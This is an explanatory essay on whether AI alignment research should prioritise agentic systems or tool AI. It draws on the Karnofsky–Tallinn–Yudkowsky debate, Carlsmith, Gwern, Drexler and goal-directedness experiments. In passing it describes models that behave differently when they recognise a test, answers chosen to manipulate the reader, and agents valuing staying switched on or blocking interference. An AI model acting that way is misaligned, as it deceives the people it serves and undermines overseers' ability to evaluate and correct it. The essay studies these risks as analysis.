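# Should alignment research focus mainly on AI agents or on AI that stays a tool?

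## The choice and where it comes from

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Since about 2011, people in and around the field have disagreed about which systems it should study. Some think it should focus on AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals, understand their own situation and can help build more capable successors, because these systems could cause the worst outcomes. Others think AI can remain a tool that informs people and leaves the acting to them. If so, researchers who study how to give a machine safe goals may be working on a problem that people could avoid by not building agents.

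Funders take a position on this question, knowingly or not, whenever they award grants. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was sceptical of alignment work for years, partly because he thought AI could remain a tool. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he called his change of mind a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund the field. The head of a safety team at an AI company makes a similar choice on a smaller scale, between studying whether a model's answers are true and clear and studying what the model does when it has broad access to the company's computers. Doctoral students also face the choice when they pick a subject, which they then study for years.

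The two possible mistakes have different consequences. A group that spends a decade on well-behaved question-answering systems may have little to offer if powerful agents are built anyway. A group that works on safe goals for agents will have wasted its effort if tools would have been enough, and it may also have made the riskier design seem normal.

### The terms

Suppose a company scores its complaints program on the number of cases it closes, and the program learns to close them without answering. The program is competent but misaligned, which means its unintended behaviour comes from what it is pursuing. If it tried to answer the complaints and produced gibberish, the problem would be a lack of skill.

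The choice between agents and tools depends partly on how alignment is defined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which could apply to a translation program. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, defines the field as the study of how to give AI goals or values that match ours. Anyone who starts from Herd's definition already leans toward focusing on agents, because a system without goals barely falls under it.

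An agent pursues an objective by choosing its outputs for the effects it expects them to have. An agent asked to book a family holiday within a fixed budget compares flights, pays for one and rebooks if the airline cancels, taking each step because it brings the holiday closer. A tool produces information or results for people to use and does not choose its outputs to bring about an outcome. A program that translates a landlord's letter into Polish is a tool because it chooses its words without regard to whether the tenant then pays the rent.

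An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions, such as a program that runs a medical advice line. This restricts the system's outputs but not how it chooses them. The program might choose the answer that best fits the evidence, or the one most likely to make the patient call again. In the second case, it is an agent that can act only through its answers.

In alignment research, self-awareness means a system's working knowledge that it is an AI and of its own situation. The term implies nothing about consciousness. A shop assistant who can spot the mystery shopper has this kind of situational knowledge, and may be politer to that customer than to others. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

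Self-improvement is AI helping to make more capable AI, either by changing itself or by doing research on its successors. A programmer who asks a chatbot to fix the code that will train the next chatbot is already using a modest form of it.

Lastly, an instrumental goal is something worth having for almost any objective. A charged phone, for example, is useful for almost anything its owner plans to do. For a machine, the standard example is staying switched on, since it can't make progress on most objectives once it is off.

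### How a language model comes to act

Most of the systems in this dispute now start from a language model. Developers gather a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and train a neural network to predict how each passage continues, adjusting the strengths of its internal connections when it predicts wrongly. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. The resulting model can imitate almost any kind of writing but isn't yet suited to a particular job. In post-training, developers prepare it for one by showing it examples of the behaviour they want and then applying reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can come from people who rate the answers or from automatic checks, such as whether a sum is right or a piece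 of code works.

The finished model still only takes in and produces text (or images and sound). A scaffold lets it act. This is ordinary program code around the model that gives it memory, software tools and repeated turns. The code gives the model a goal and prompts it for the next step. The model writes, say, a command to open a web page. The code executes the command, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This loop runs until the model signals that the task is finished or a person stops it. Bengio and colleagues' list of agents includes Claude Code, which writes software, and Manus, which can search the web, develop software and make purchases online.

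Under this arrangement, dividing research effort is harder than it looked in 2011. The same trained model can answer a question in a chat window and run a purchasing loop, so a research project on that model doesn't clearly belong to either agent research or tool research.

### From 2011 to 2023

On 10 May 2011 Karnofsky spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and founding engineer of Skype. They discussed the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation that worked on what it called Friendly AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Karnofsky wanted to know whether its research was worth anything. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the transcript in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, along with their emails until late June. The tool idea developed in those emails.

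Karnofsky suggested that if a computer can work out what the world will look like after each of several possible actions, its makers can have it report the results and stop there, much as Google Maps shows a route without driving the car. Tallinn admitted that he had not considered a version of this in which the program never improves itself. A day later he objected that anyone could connect a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the oracle for the next action and then carried it out. This fairly describes a scaffold, though Tallinn wrote it more than a decade before scaffolds became common.

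Both men thought that such a program would be hazardous in the wrong hands. Tallinn thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work) had at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades, and Karnofsky did not find that unreasonable. They disagreed about which kind of AGI would come first. Tallinn paraphrased Karnofsky as more than 99% confident that, barring disasters, the first AGI would be a reporting program, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI. Karnofsky answered that this was not exactly his position but might be close enough for the purpose. Tallinn's own confidence in that prediction was below 10%, and probably below 1%. This difference was enough to explain why Tallinn valued the institute's work and Karnofsky did not.

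It also led them to give different advice. Tallinn wanted many more safety groups to study the whole range of possible designs, including reporting programs, and to build practical devices such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut a system down if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky thought that gathering knowledge so long before it could be used was probably a waste, because a later team with better software would quickly reproduce it. He would rather have seen the institute prove its abilities on something it could sell, such as speech recognition. Amodei had the more basic worry that the categories of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI might not apply to whatever people ended up building.

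In 2012 Karnofsky published a long criticism of the institute. A reader reposted its second objection as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, and the dispute takes its vocabulary from this text. Karnofsky wrote that the institute appeared to neglect the distinction between tools and agents. When its researchers did discuss oracles, they meant an agent locked in a box, which was not what he was proposing. He asked them to treat the tool as the default picture of AGI, or else publish an argument for why AGI would have to be an agent. He also asked them to expect that a general-purpose tool, once it existed, would help so much with the problem of safe agents that earlier theory might become redundant. Karnofsky granted that somebody might build an agent anyway in a race for power, but he argued that a person that reckless would not pause to apply a theory of Friendliness.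 He suggested security measures to stop the launch instead. His idea still has a following. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has an entry, *Tool AI*, which lists it as a possible "solution (or dissolution)" of the alignment problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied the same year. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023), a discussion that looked back on the exchange eleven years later, summarizes his reply as claiming that tool AI is far from trivial and is not obviously how AGI should or will be developed. Yudkowsky called for full-time specialists in the safety of advanced AI who could compare designs, including tools, on technical grounds. He expected a safe tool to need mostly the same people and skills as a safe agent. If he was right, the division of effort matters less than either side supposed,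 since much of the work on one design would also help with the other.

By 2016 Karnofsky still saw some potential in tools, but he thought there was a greater risk than he had previously believed that the approach would prove infeasible. He had long taken AI experts' silence about the risk as a sign that they knew a good counterargument, and his best guess was that it was the distinction between tools and agents. But when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to wide attention, he saw no AI researcher using that argument. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds a technical reason. He thought reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. His picture of a tool had also relied on people being able to see how a program reached its conclusions, which he thought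 both reinforcement learning and deep learning made very hard.

This reversal is weaker evidence than it may seem because the largest factor, by Karnofsky's own ranking, was his discovery that the experts had no hidden rebuttal. That is evidence about AI researchers, and only indirectly about what AI will be like. Only the point about reinforcement learning still counts.

Language models later gave both sides some support. The 2023 retrospective on the tool versus agent prediction credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, since a chatbot that answers questions is much like his tool. It also noted that developers were turning these models into agents as fast as they could because there was so much money in it.

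In the same year Herd published "AGI isn't just a technology", a post about the public debate on AI. Herd argued that sceptics who call AI a technology are often not picturing something with full agency, meaning something that pursues goals and chooses its own subgoals, which might include keeping people from interfering. Herd thought the risks from such a system were more severe and easier to grasp than those from other AI, and concluded that people should discuss them first and the other risks afterwards, as a separate subject. In the comments, Herd extended this advice to research, explaining a decision to keep working on futures with agentic AI because those seemed the dangerous ones. The comments also describe the systems in question as agentic, self-aware and potentially self-improving, and warn that researchers will probably have to get their predictions about them right within the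 first few tries.

Herd's position assumes that fully agentic AI is coming fairly soon. This expectation relies on an argument by the essayist Gwern Branwen that tools tend to become agents because agents are more useful. Herd wrote that without such AI, there would be far less to worry about. Herd is also not very confident that alignment work will succeed, puts humanity's chance of long-term survival at around 50%, and thinks researchers do not yet understand the alignment problem well enough.

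### The judgements the decision needs

Herd's advice and Karnofsky's original advice each combine several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. Someone dividing a budget has to consider the claims separately, in roughly this order.

1. What counts as an agent? A chatbot with a web browser sits awkwardly between the definitions, and until somebody settles where it goes, nobody can tell how much of today's research is about agents.
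2. Will AI stay a tool? Karnofsky and Tallinn differed on this by a factor of at least ten, and the answer determines how often research on agents will find a use.
3. How dangerous are agents? There is a general argument that they are the worst kind, which needs testing on its own terms, and there is now a record of incidents and experiments to set beside it.
4. How dangerous is AI without agency? Karnofsky himself feared that the owner of a powerful reporting program would use it to design superweapons.
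5. Can anyone build a highly capable AI that is not an agent? If so, research could change the answer to the second question instead of merely predicting it.
6. How do the answers become a split? This depends on their sizes, on how much work others are already doing, and on transfer, the share of the benefit of research on one kind of system that carries over to the other.

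## Telling an agent from a tool

People who disagree about whether a chatbot with a web browser is an agent often have different objects in mind. One means the trained network, another means the network plus the scaffold that lets it click on links, and a third means the whole service, including its users, so they could all be right. Anyone classifying a system should therefore first decide what counts as part of it, and then ask whether it selects its outputs for their effects, whether its training rewarded effects, and whether its plans use knowledge of its own position. The answers usually place the system on a scale between tool and agent, since few real systems fit either definition perfectly.

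### Fixing the boundary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that measuring a system's agency requires first choosing a reference frame, a set of decisions about how to look at the system. One decision is where the system ends. In an example they borrow from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick, which counts as part of the person for some purposes and part of the surroundings for others. Observers also have to decide what counts as the source of an action, as meaningful pursuit of a goal and as adapting to circumstances. Depending on these decisions, the same thermostat can count as having agency or lacking it.

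*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency depend on the observer's perspective rather than being an objective feature of the system. It proposes looking for agency in how a system processes information instead. The objection is serious for a general science of agency, but it matters less to someone dividing a research budget, because their purpose determines which frame to use. A company about to release a coding product should draw the line around the model, its scaffold and its permissions, since that is what it will release. A team studying a network before its use has been decided should draw the line around the network. It makes sense to include the users when they do more or less whatever the model suggests.

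### Calculate, then display or execute

In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from what follows in nearly all modern software, and could therefore instruct a program to communicate the result instead of acting on it.

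Karnofsky had already sketched such a program for Tallinn, as a picture of what a Google Maps with general intelligence might look like. Yudkowsky's answer of 2012, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, reproduces it. Put into plainer words, it runs as follows:

```
score = work out what the user wants
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if score(outcome) beats the best so far:
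        best = action
report(best)
```

If the last line said "execute" instead of "report", the program would be an agent in Karnofsky's sense.

Whether the program is a tool or an agent depends largely on what its prediction line predicts. A route planner estimates how long the journey will take if the driver follows the route, not what the driver will do after seeing the screen. A commenter on Karnofsky's objection noticed that the sketch leaves this open. The program could predict what happens if people carry out the action, or what happens if the program outputs it. In the second case, it would choose its messages for their effect on the person reading them, which makes it an agent even though its last line is still "report".

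Yudkowsky found a similar problem in the last line. The chess computer Deep Blue could advise a player to move a pawn, but its full reason would be a tree of billions of possible continuations, which no player could check. If the designers require explanations that people can understand, the program has to choose among explanations, and a natural way to do so is by their predicted effect on the listener's beliefs. Yudkowsky repeats a reader's example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that death is certain and near. The patient believes it and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

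The example is contrived and depends on somebody building the explanation step that way, and Yudkowsky did not say that any particular failure was certain. A screen that lists the same three figures for every route leaves no wording to choose. Karnofsky's sketch therefore holds up well for the real Google Maps, but less well for a language model, because all of the model's output involves a choice of wording.

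### What planning requires

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, needed a definition that would pick out the systems for which power over people could be a useful means. He chose agentic planning, in which a system uses models of the world to plan how to reach its objectives and then acts on those plans. The models represent which actions lead to which outcomes, and the system selects actions whose outcomes rate well. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. An AI system does not have to copy the human thought process, but it must do something close enough to planning that an observer who assumes it is planning will predict its behaviour correctly.

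Carlsmith does not require an agentic planner to have an explicit objective function (a formula inside it that scores outcomes), and describing it as maximising one need not be helpful. It need not modify itself, learn after release or have a robot body. It also needs no particular range of actions, so a program that can only answer questions may qualify. A system still counts if it plans only in some circumstances or only once somebody has given it a task, and even if outsiders cannot tell whether it is planning.

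A model can generate a plan without planning in the sense relevant to agency. Carlsmith imagines giving a text predictor like GPT-3, a 2020 language model, an opening line that announces an excellent business plan. The model may well continue with a plan, but it produces those words because they are likely to come next, and no part of the process selects them to make a business succeed. Similarly, a novelist who writes a convincing bank robbery has not planned one in this sense.

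One way to tell these cases apart is to change the consequences and see whether the behaviour changes. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition, under which an agent is a system that would act differently if it knew that its actions had different results. Suppose the business in the example has just lost its only supplier. A planner with that information would look for another supplier. A generator would change its text only as much as such news changes what documents of that kind usually contain. A capable model can produce similar text in either case, so the test works better on systems that also carry out their plans.

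Carlsmith's other condition, strategic awareness, requires the system's models to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the world around it. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. It also has to use this knowledge when it plans. A chat model can write a competent essay about AI systems that resist being switched off, but the essay alone is no evidence that the knowledge affects what the model does.

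### What training can reveal

Developers often can't see directly whether a model selects outputs for their effects, but they know how they trained it. In pre-training, a model's guess can't change the text it is predicting, so the model isn't rewarded for influencing anything. Training on human ratings rewards a small effect, pleasing the rater. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks goes further, because the score may depend on whether the software works after a long series of commands, each of which changes what the next one can achieve.

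The latter kinds of training make selection for effects more likely but don't prove it, and pure prediction doesn't rule it out. Carlsmith allows that a large text predictor might do something like agentic planning while producing its output, and that the output may not reveal this. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, carries out complex strategies over long games, but he is unsure whether it represents their long-term consequences.

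### Placing systems on a scale

Miehling and colleagues grade agency by how a system generates actions, how it models their outcomes and how it adapts. A thermostat reacts to the temperature without modelling outcomes. A self-driving car models how steering and braking will change its position. A person can also imagine what would have happened otherwise, and can drop a whole strategy that isn't working. Miehling and colleagues rank a language model below the car on modelling outcomes because, in their view, it captures only correlations between prompts and responses. That judgement is about a model without tools in early 2025, and it is hard to apply to one that runs code, reads the error message and tries something else.

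The table below applies the whole procedure to five systems. The judgements about the company planner and AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, follow Carlsmith.

| System and boundary | Does it select outputs for their effects? | Did training reward effects? | Do its plans use knowledge of its own position? | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps: route program and display | No. It scores journeys, and the display has no aim of its own | No, on Karnofsky's description | No | Tool |
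| AlphaGo: the program that plays | Yes, for their effect on winning | Yes, through games won and lost | No. Its models end at the edge of the board | Agent in a very narrow world |
| Chat model answering one question: model and chat window | Unclear. It may aim at a fitting answer or at approval | Partly, where people rated its answers | Unclear. It may have the knowledge without using it | In between, nearer to a tool |
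| Coding agent: model, scaffold and permissions | Yes. It picks commands to get the software working | Often, through tests that the code must pass | Partly. It works with its own permissions, but wider awareness needs testing | Agent |
| Company planner: all modules together | Yes, for their effect on earnings | Not necessarily. Each module may learn only its own narrow job | Yes, as Carlsmith describes it | Agent made of parts that are not agents |

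Carlsmith describes a company planner that automates a chief executive's long-term strategy. One module predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings. Another generates plans that the predictor rates highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks an approved plan into tasks and hands them to further systems. None of these modules has to be trying to raise the company's earnings, but the system as a whole is designed to do so.

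### Common mistakes

A safety review that examined each part of the company planner separately would find a forecaster, a text generator, a classifier and a scheduler. It might reasonably pass all of them, but it would be judging the whole system only by its parts. Human oversight can be a useful check on such a system, but Carlsmith points out that a person in charge of one step might as well be another module if their work does not meaningfully constrain the overall behaviour. Judging the parts only by the whole would also be a mistake, because research on accurate forecasts still applies to a forecaster inside an agent.

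The type of output is also a poor guide to whether a system is an agent, although people assume that a system that only produces text is a tool and one that moves things is an agent. A question-answering program can choose its answers for their effect on the reader, and a robot that twitches at random plans nothing. Acting without permission is a poor sign of agency as well. As Yudkowsky observed, a car applies stability control without the driver's permission. This is automatic, but a fixed response to a skid is much more like a thermostat's behavior than like planning.

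A system without a stated goal may still have one. Karnofsky classified Google Maps as a tool partly because it has no single quantity to maximise. That reasoning suits software whose programmers wrote every scoring rule, but a neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of adjusted connections, and whatever it pursues need not appear as a line that anyone can read. Finding a goal that fits a system's behaviour doesn't show that the system is an agent either, because such a goal can be found for anything. Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees. One can say that its goal is 20 degrees, just as one can say that a rock's goal is to roll downhill.

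### Attempts to measure it

If agency comes in degrees, it would help to have a number. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to produce one. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has towards a given goal. This separates effort from skill, so that a clumsy model that does its best can score higher than a gifted one that doesn't bother. The formula compares a model's performance with two reference points:

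goal-directedness = (actual − random) ÷ (full use of its abilities − random)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give 15 cm on average, and full use of the model's measuring skill would give 18 cm. If it builds a 17 cm tower, its score is two thirds, because it gained 2 of the possible 3 cm over random choice.

The difficult part is working out what a model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. The researchers gave each model simulated blocks and let it measure their heights any number of times, with random error in each measurement. They first tested measuring as a separate task and recorded the model's mistakes, then simulated how well it would do in the full task if it measured just as carefully. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, build the towers while random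 errors and stray Wikipedia passages interfered, or do everything at once.

Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, even though the main tasks used at most five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked roughly the same across tasks, and the ranking largely matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Encouragement in the prompt helped Gemini 2.0 Flash somewhat, but not nearly enough to reach full goal-directedness.

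The researchers tested these models in March and April 2025, without elaborate scaffolds, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. A more lasting limitation is that the measure covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained a model to keep its outputs short, which would work against careful measuring. In that case a low score would be a sign of a competing goal, which is what someone worried about misalignment would most want to know about.

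Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, went further by looking inside the model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through simulated mazes one square at a time. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which no longer had any use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze, with two equally short routes, it took the one with the useless key about two thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. Nobody had given it the goal of collecting keys, so the result is limited evidence that a system's goals can't be reliably inferred from its instructions.

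They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct what the network represented about each square of the maze from its internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but they usually put the model and its destination in about the right place. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the reconstructed map. A model that walks the wrong way may therefore be pursuing its goal with a bad map, and an observer who only watched its behaviour could mistake this for a lack of purpose. Some of these matches may be luck, since there are only four possible moves. The probes also can't show that the model uses the map. When the researchers altered single layers at the positions the probes had read, the model's choices did not change.

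### Is the distinction confused?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that agency can be separated from capability. His 2023 post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, responds to people who said that language models had turned out not to want much and asked when those who had expected agents would change their minds. He uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, judged by what a system does. If Soares is right, a tool is largely a system that isn't yet good at long tasks, and sorting systems into tools and agents mostly sorts them by capability. He calls the post vague and its central point almost tautological.

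The results of Everitt and colleagues count somewhat against treating a skill and the use of it as the same thing. GPT-4o built a specified arrangement of blocks almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than other models when it also had to work out the arrangement. However, stacking five blocks is a short task, and Soares's claim is about long ones, such as large engineering projects, which a system that doesn't persist is unlikely to finish. The distinction could be clear for the systems of 2025 but much less clear for later ones.

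A broader version of the objection holds that the line between tools and agents is like the line between living and non-living matter, and that nobody understands either well enough to make predictions with it. No definition here is precise enough for a proof, and Carlsmith lists muddy concepts in this area among the most likely ways for his argument to mislead. Still, biologists can measure how fast viruses spread even though they disagree about whether viruses are alive. Similarly, we can find out whether a coding agent tries another approach after its first command fails, even if we disagree about whether it counts as an agent.

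Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, objects on moral grounds to calling AI an agent. Margaryan holds that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and that current machines can't do these things. In Margaryan's view, calling AI an agent takes agency away from people and gives it to machines, or more accurately to whoever designs and controls them. Margaryan wants AI to remain a tool under firm human control.

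Much of this is compatible with the technical definition, which doesn't imply that an agent has moral responsibility or an inner life. A program can choose its outputs for their effects while its owner remains fully answerable for them. Margaryan is right that the word "agent" makes it easy to evade responsibility. "The agent deleted the files" leaves out the company that gave it permission to delete them. But "tool" can mislead as well, because people don't expect a tool to act on its own. A company that thinks of its purchasing program as a calculator may not check what the program does when a supplier refuses an order. The claim that AI should remain under human control is about what people ought to build, not whether a particular system already selects its outputs for their effects.

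## Estimating whether AI will stay a tool

Margaryan wants AI to remain a tool, but whether it does depends mostly on what companies, armies and customers gain by letting a program act on its own, and on whether anybody stops them. Coding agents are already on sale, so the remaining uncertainty is how much work people will hand to agents, how soon, and in which fields.

### What people gain by letting a program act

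Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose out to agents, first because agents are worth more money. (The essay uses "agent" for systems that learned to act by reinforcement learning, which is narrower than systems that choose outputs for their effects.) People want results, but a tool only gives advice and leaves a person to act on it, which is slow. A trader can't use even excellent advice about which share to hold for the next few microseconds, because the price will have moved before anyone can read it.

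Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the cost of that slowness. Let h be the share of a job's time that goes on human review, and let s be the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. Then:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

The total speedup can't exceed 1 ÷ h, however large s becomes. If review takes half the time, the whole job can run at most twice as fast, and if it takes a tenth, at most ten times as fast.

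| Share of time spent on review | Rest of the job 10 times faster | Rest of the job 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| One tenth | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| One hundredth | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

The temptation to drop the review also grows as the AI improves. Suppose an insurer spends ten hours on a claim, five preparing it and five having a manager review it. Dropping the review would halve the time. Once software prepares the claim a hundred times faster, dropping the review would cut the time from five hours and three minutes to three minutes, making the insurer about a hundred times faster. Gwern adds that a firm may accept this trade even when the automated version is worse in other respects.

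Sometimes the human reviewer also makes the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, the human partners' mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

Under Amdahl's law, human review slows a process much only when it takes up a large share of the total time. If a drug trial takes five years and a committee spends a week approving the plan, the review takes up about 0.4% of the time. An insurer can also check ten times as many claims by employing ten managers instead of one, although each customer still waits as long. The pressure to remove human review is strongest where decisions are quick, frequent and sequential, as in trading, network defence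 or writing software.

The law is also about approval, which isn't quite the same as agency. A program that picks a plan for its effects is already an agent, even if it then waits for a person to approve the plan. The arithmetic predicts that this approval step will disappear.

### Whether acting makes a system smarter

Gwern also argues that agents will be better at thinking, because a system that can choose its own data and computation can learn more with less of both. Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a glue fails, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, to within a tenth of a degree. If it tests random temperatures, it needs roughly a thousand tests. If it chooses each temperature, it can try 50 degrees, then 25 or 75 depending on whether the glue fails, and keep halving the range, which takes only ten tests. Research on active learning, in which a program picks the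 examples it learns from, has produced many similar results.

Gwern finds similar gains at every level of a neural network, including in choosing which part of a picture to examine, how long to compute, and how large a correction to make after an error. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman strength, partly because it could explore positions that no human game contained. A robot arm also needs to try things out, because a collection of random arm movements would probably include no successful grips to learn from.

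Gwern's essay also gives what it calls a trivial proof that an agent can match any tool, since it can always restrict itself to giving answers, and can do better whenever acting helps. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless, and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so even when these conditions are met, it doesn't settle which one a company can build and trust next year.

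Most of these choices are also very different from pursuing a goal in the world. The glue program picks tests for the information they will provide, so it is an agent under a broad definition, but it has no model of people and no use for power over them. Evidence that choosing data helps is therefore much weaker evidence that developers will need systems with the strategic awareness that worries Carlsmith.

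Language models also learned a great deal without choosing anything, since pre-training uses a fixed body of text. *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023) uses this fact to support a rival picture, in which a model that keeps getting better at continuing text becomes a general problem-solver without becoming an agent. Other agents can then use its intelligence. Such an agent may be a person, or it may be another AI made by adding reinforcement learning or a suitable prompt to the same model. Allowing for the second case concedes much of Gwern's argument.

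Reinforcement learning has become more important since then. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the solutions. Developers find it harder to use when nobody can define success exactly or when results take a long time to appear, as in choosing a research topic. Gwern's claim about intelligence looked doubtful for the language models of 2023 but seems much more plausible now, at least for work that a computer can check.

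### Agents by design, by convenience or by accident

Carlsmith groups the pressures toward AI agents by how an agent might come about. People may want agents because they are useful. Selling a product or running a successful experiment requires choosing actions by their likely results, often in a new situation with little room for trial and error. A system that can't do this can't automate such tasks.

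Developers may also build agents that nobody specifically asked for. The cheapest way to automate a hundred office jobs might be to train one general agent and adapt it to each job. Carlsmith compares this to flammable tables. Customers might be just as happy with fireproof tables, but they will get flammable ones if flammable wood is the cheapest material.

Agency may also arise as a by-product of training. If planning is a very useful way to think, training a system hard enough on some other task, such as predicting text, might produce planning inside it, and its designers might not expect this.

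Carlsmith gives the most weight to how useful agents are, and would be substantially reassured to learn that they weren't uniquely useful. He also lists reasons to expect less agency. Translating a letter or classifying a protein doesn't seem to need planning, at least at 2021 levels of performance, and specialised systems may need less planning than general ones. The dangers of agents may also push developers towards other designs.

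He has a low opinion of the common argument that if people use an ability to do a task, a machine will need it too. People might have expected a self-driving car to need a broad understanding of what is going on around it, for example, but the cars of 2021 had little of this. Herd adds a further pressure in *AGI isn't just a technology*, expecting developers to want systems that set their own subgoals because this lets a system work backwards from a result and break a problem into parts. The warning applies here too, since Herd's main support is that setting subgoals is crucial when people solve problems.

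### General ability without a general agent

The most developed alternative forecast is in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). Drexler proposed that advanced AI would arrive as a growing collection of services, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a limited task, such as translating, designing aircraft parts, or combining the results of other services. AI research is also one of these tasks, so the collection can produce new services and improve the old ones.

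Many people expected agents partly because they pictured rapid progress as a single machine rewriting itself. Drexler removes this reason by arguing that AI research consists of tasks, so AI will gradually automate it as it automates human tasks in general. No system has to modify itself or want anything for this to happen. A translation service could draw on more knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry than any person has and still only translate text.

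Drexler's forecast includes agents as one product among many, and customers can order one for a particular job. But he argues that a general agent would add little to what the collection already provides. He also thinks competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. He distinguishes taking part in AI research from guiding and monitoring it, which people can do without being involved in every step. If he is right about that, Amdahl's law matters less, because the reviewer no longer holds up the work at each step.

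In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he objected that powerful services would each be hard to make safe, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

Ngo gave the writing of his own post as an example. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and reading, and kept revising it as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could hold that impression while another did the writing. Developers could let the parts of a system learn how to divide the work themselves, and Ngo expected this to perform better. But then nobody would know what task each part performs, and the forecast depends on people knowing this. He also noted that people reuse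 the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services need the same abilities, merging the services saves effort.

Ngo then asked what would happen if the services did arrive first. A chief executive who can't improve on one AI's advice or another's work no longer adds anything, so the company has a reason to remove them. The services then merge into one system that decides and acts, perhaps with an instruction as open-ended as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and thought it a more relevant threat than the others under discussion.

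After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, Drexler revisited his forecast that specialised systems would provide specialised services. Language models had instead provided translation, conversation and programming from a single technology. He found this partly reassuring, because developers could fit a general model to a narrow role and because the models had learned so much without acting. But he also thought general agents now looked easier to achieve, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable.

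Ngo was right that shared abilities would favour one general system, and Drexler was right that people would mostly use it for separate jobs with a beginning and an end. But neither point implies that the products are tools. A coding agent that works on one company's software for an afternoon fits Drexler's description of a service, and it still picks its commands for their effects. Drexler's forecast of AI services is a reason to doubt that one vast agent will run everything, but it is little evidence about whether AI will stay a tool.

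### Scoring the forecasts in 2023

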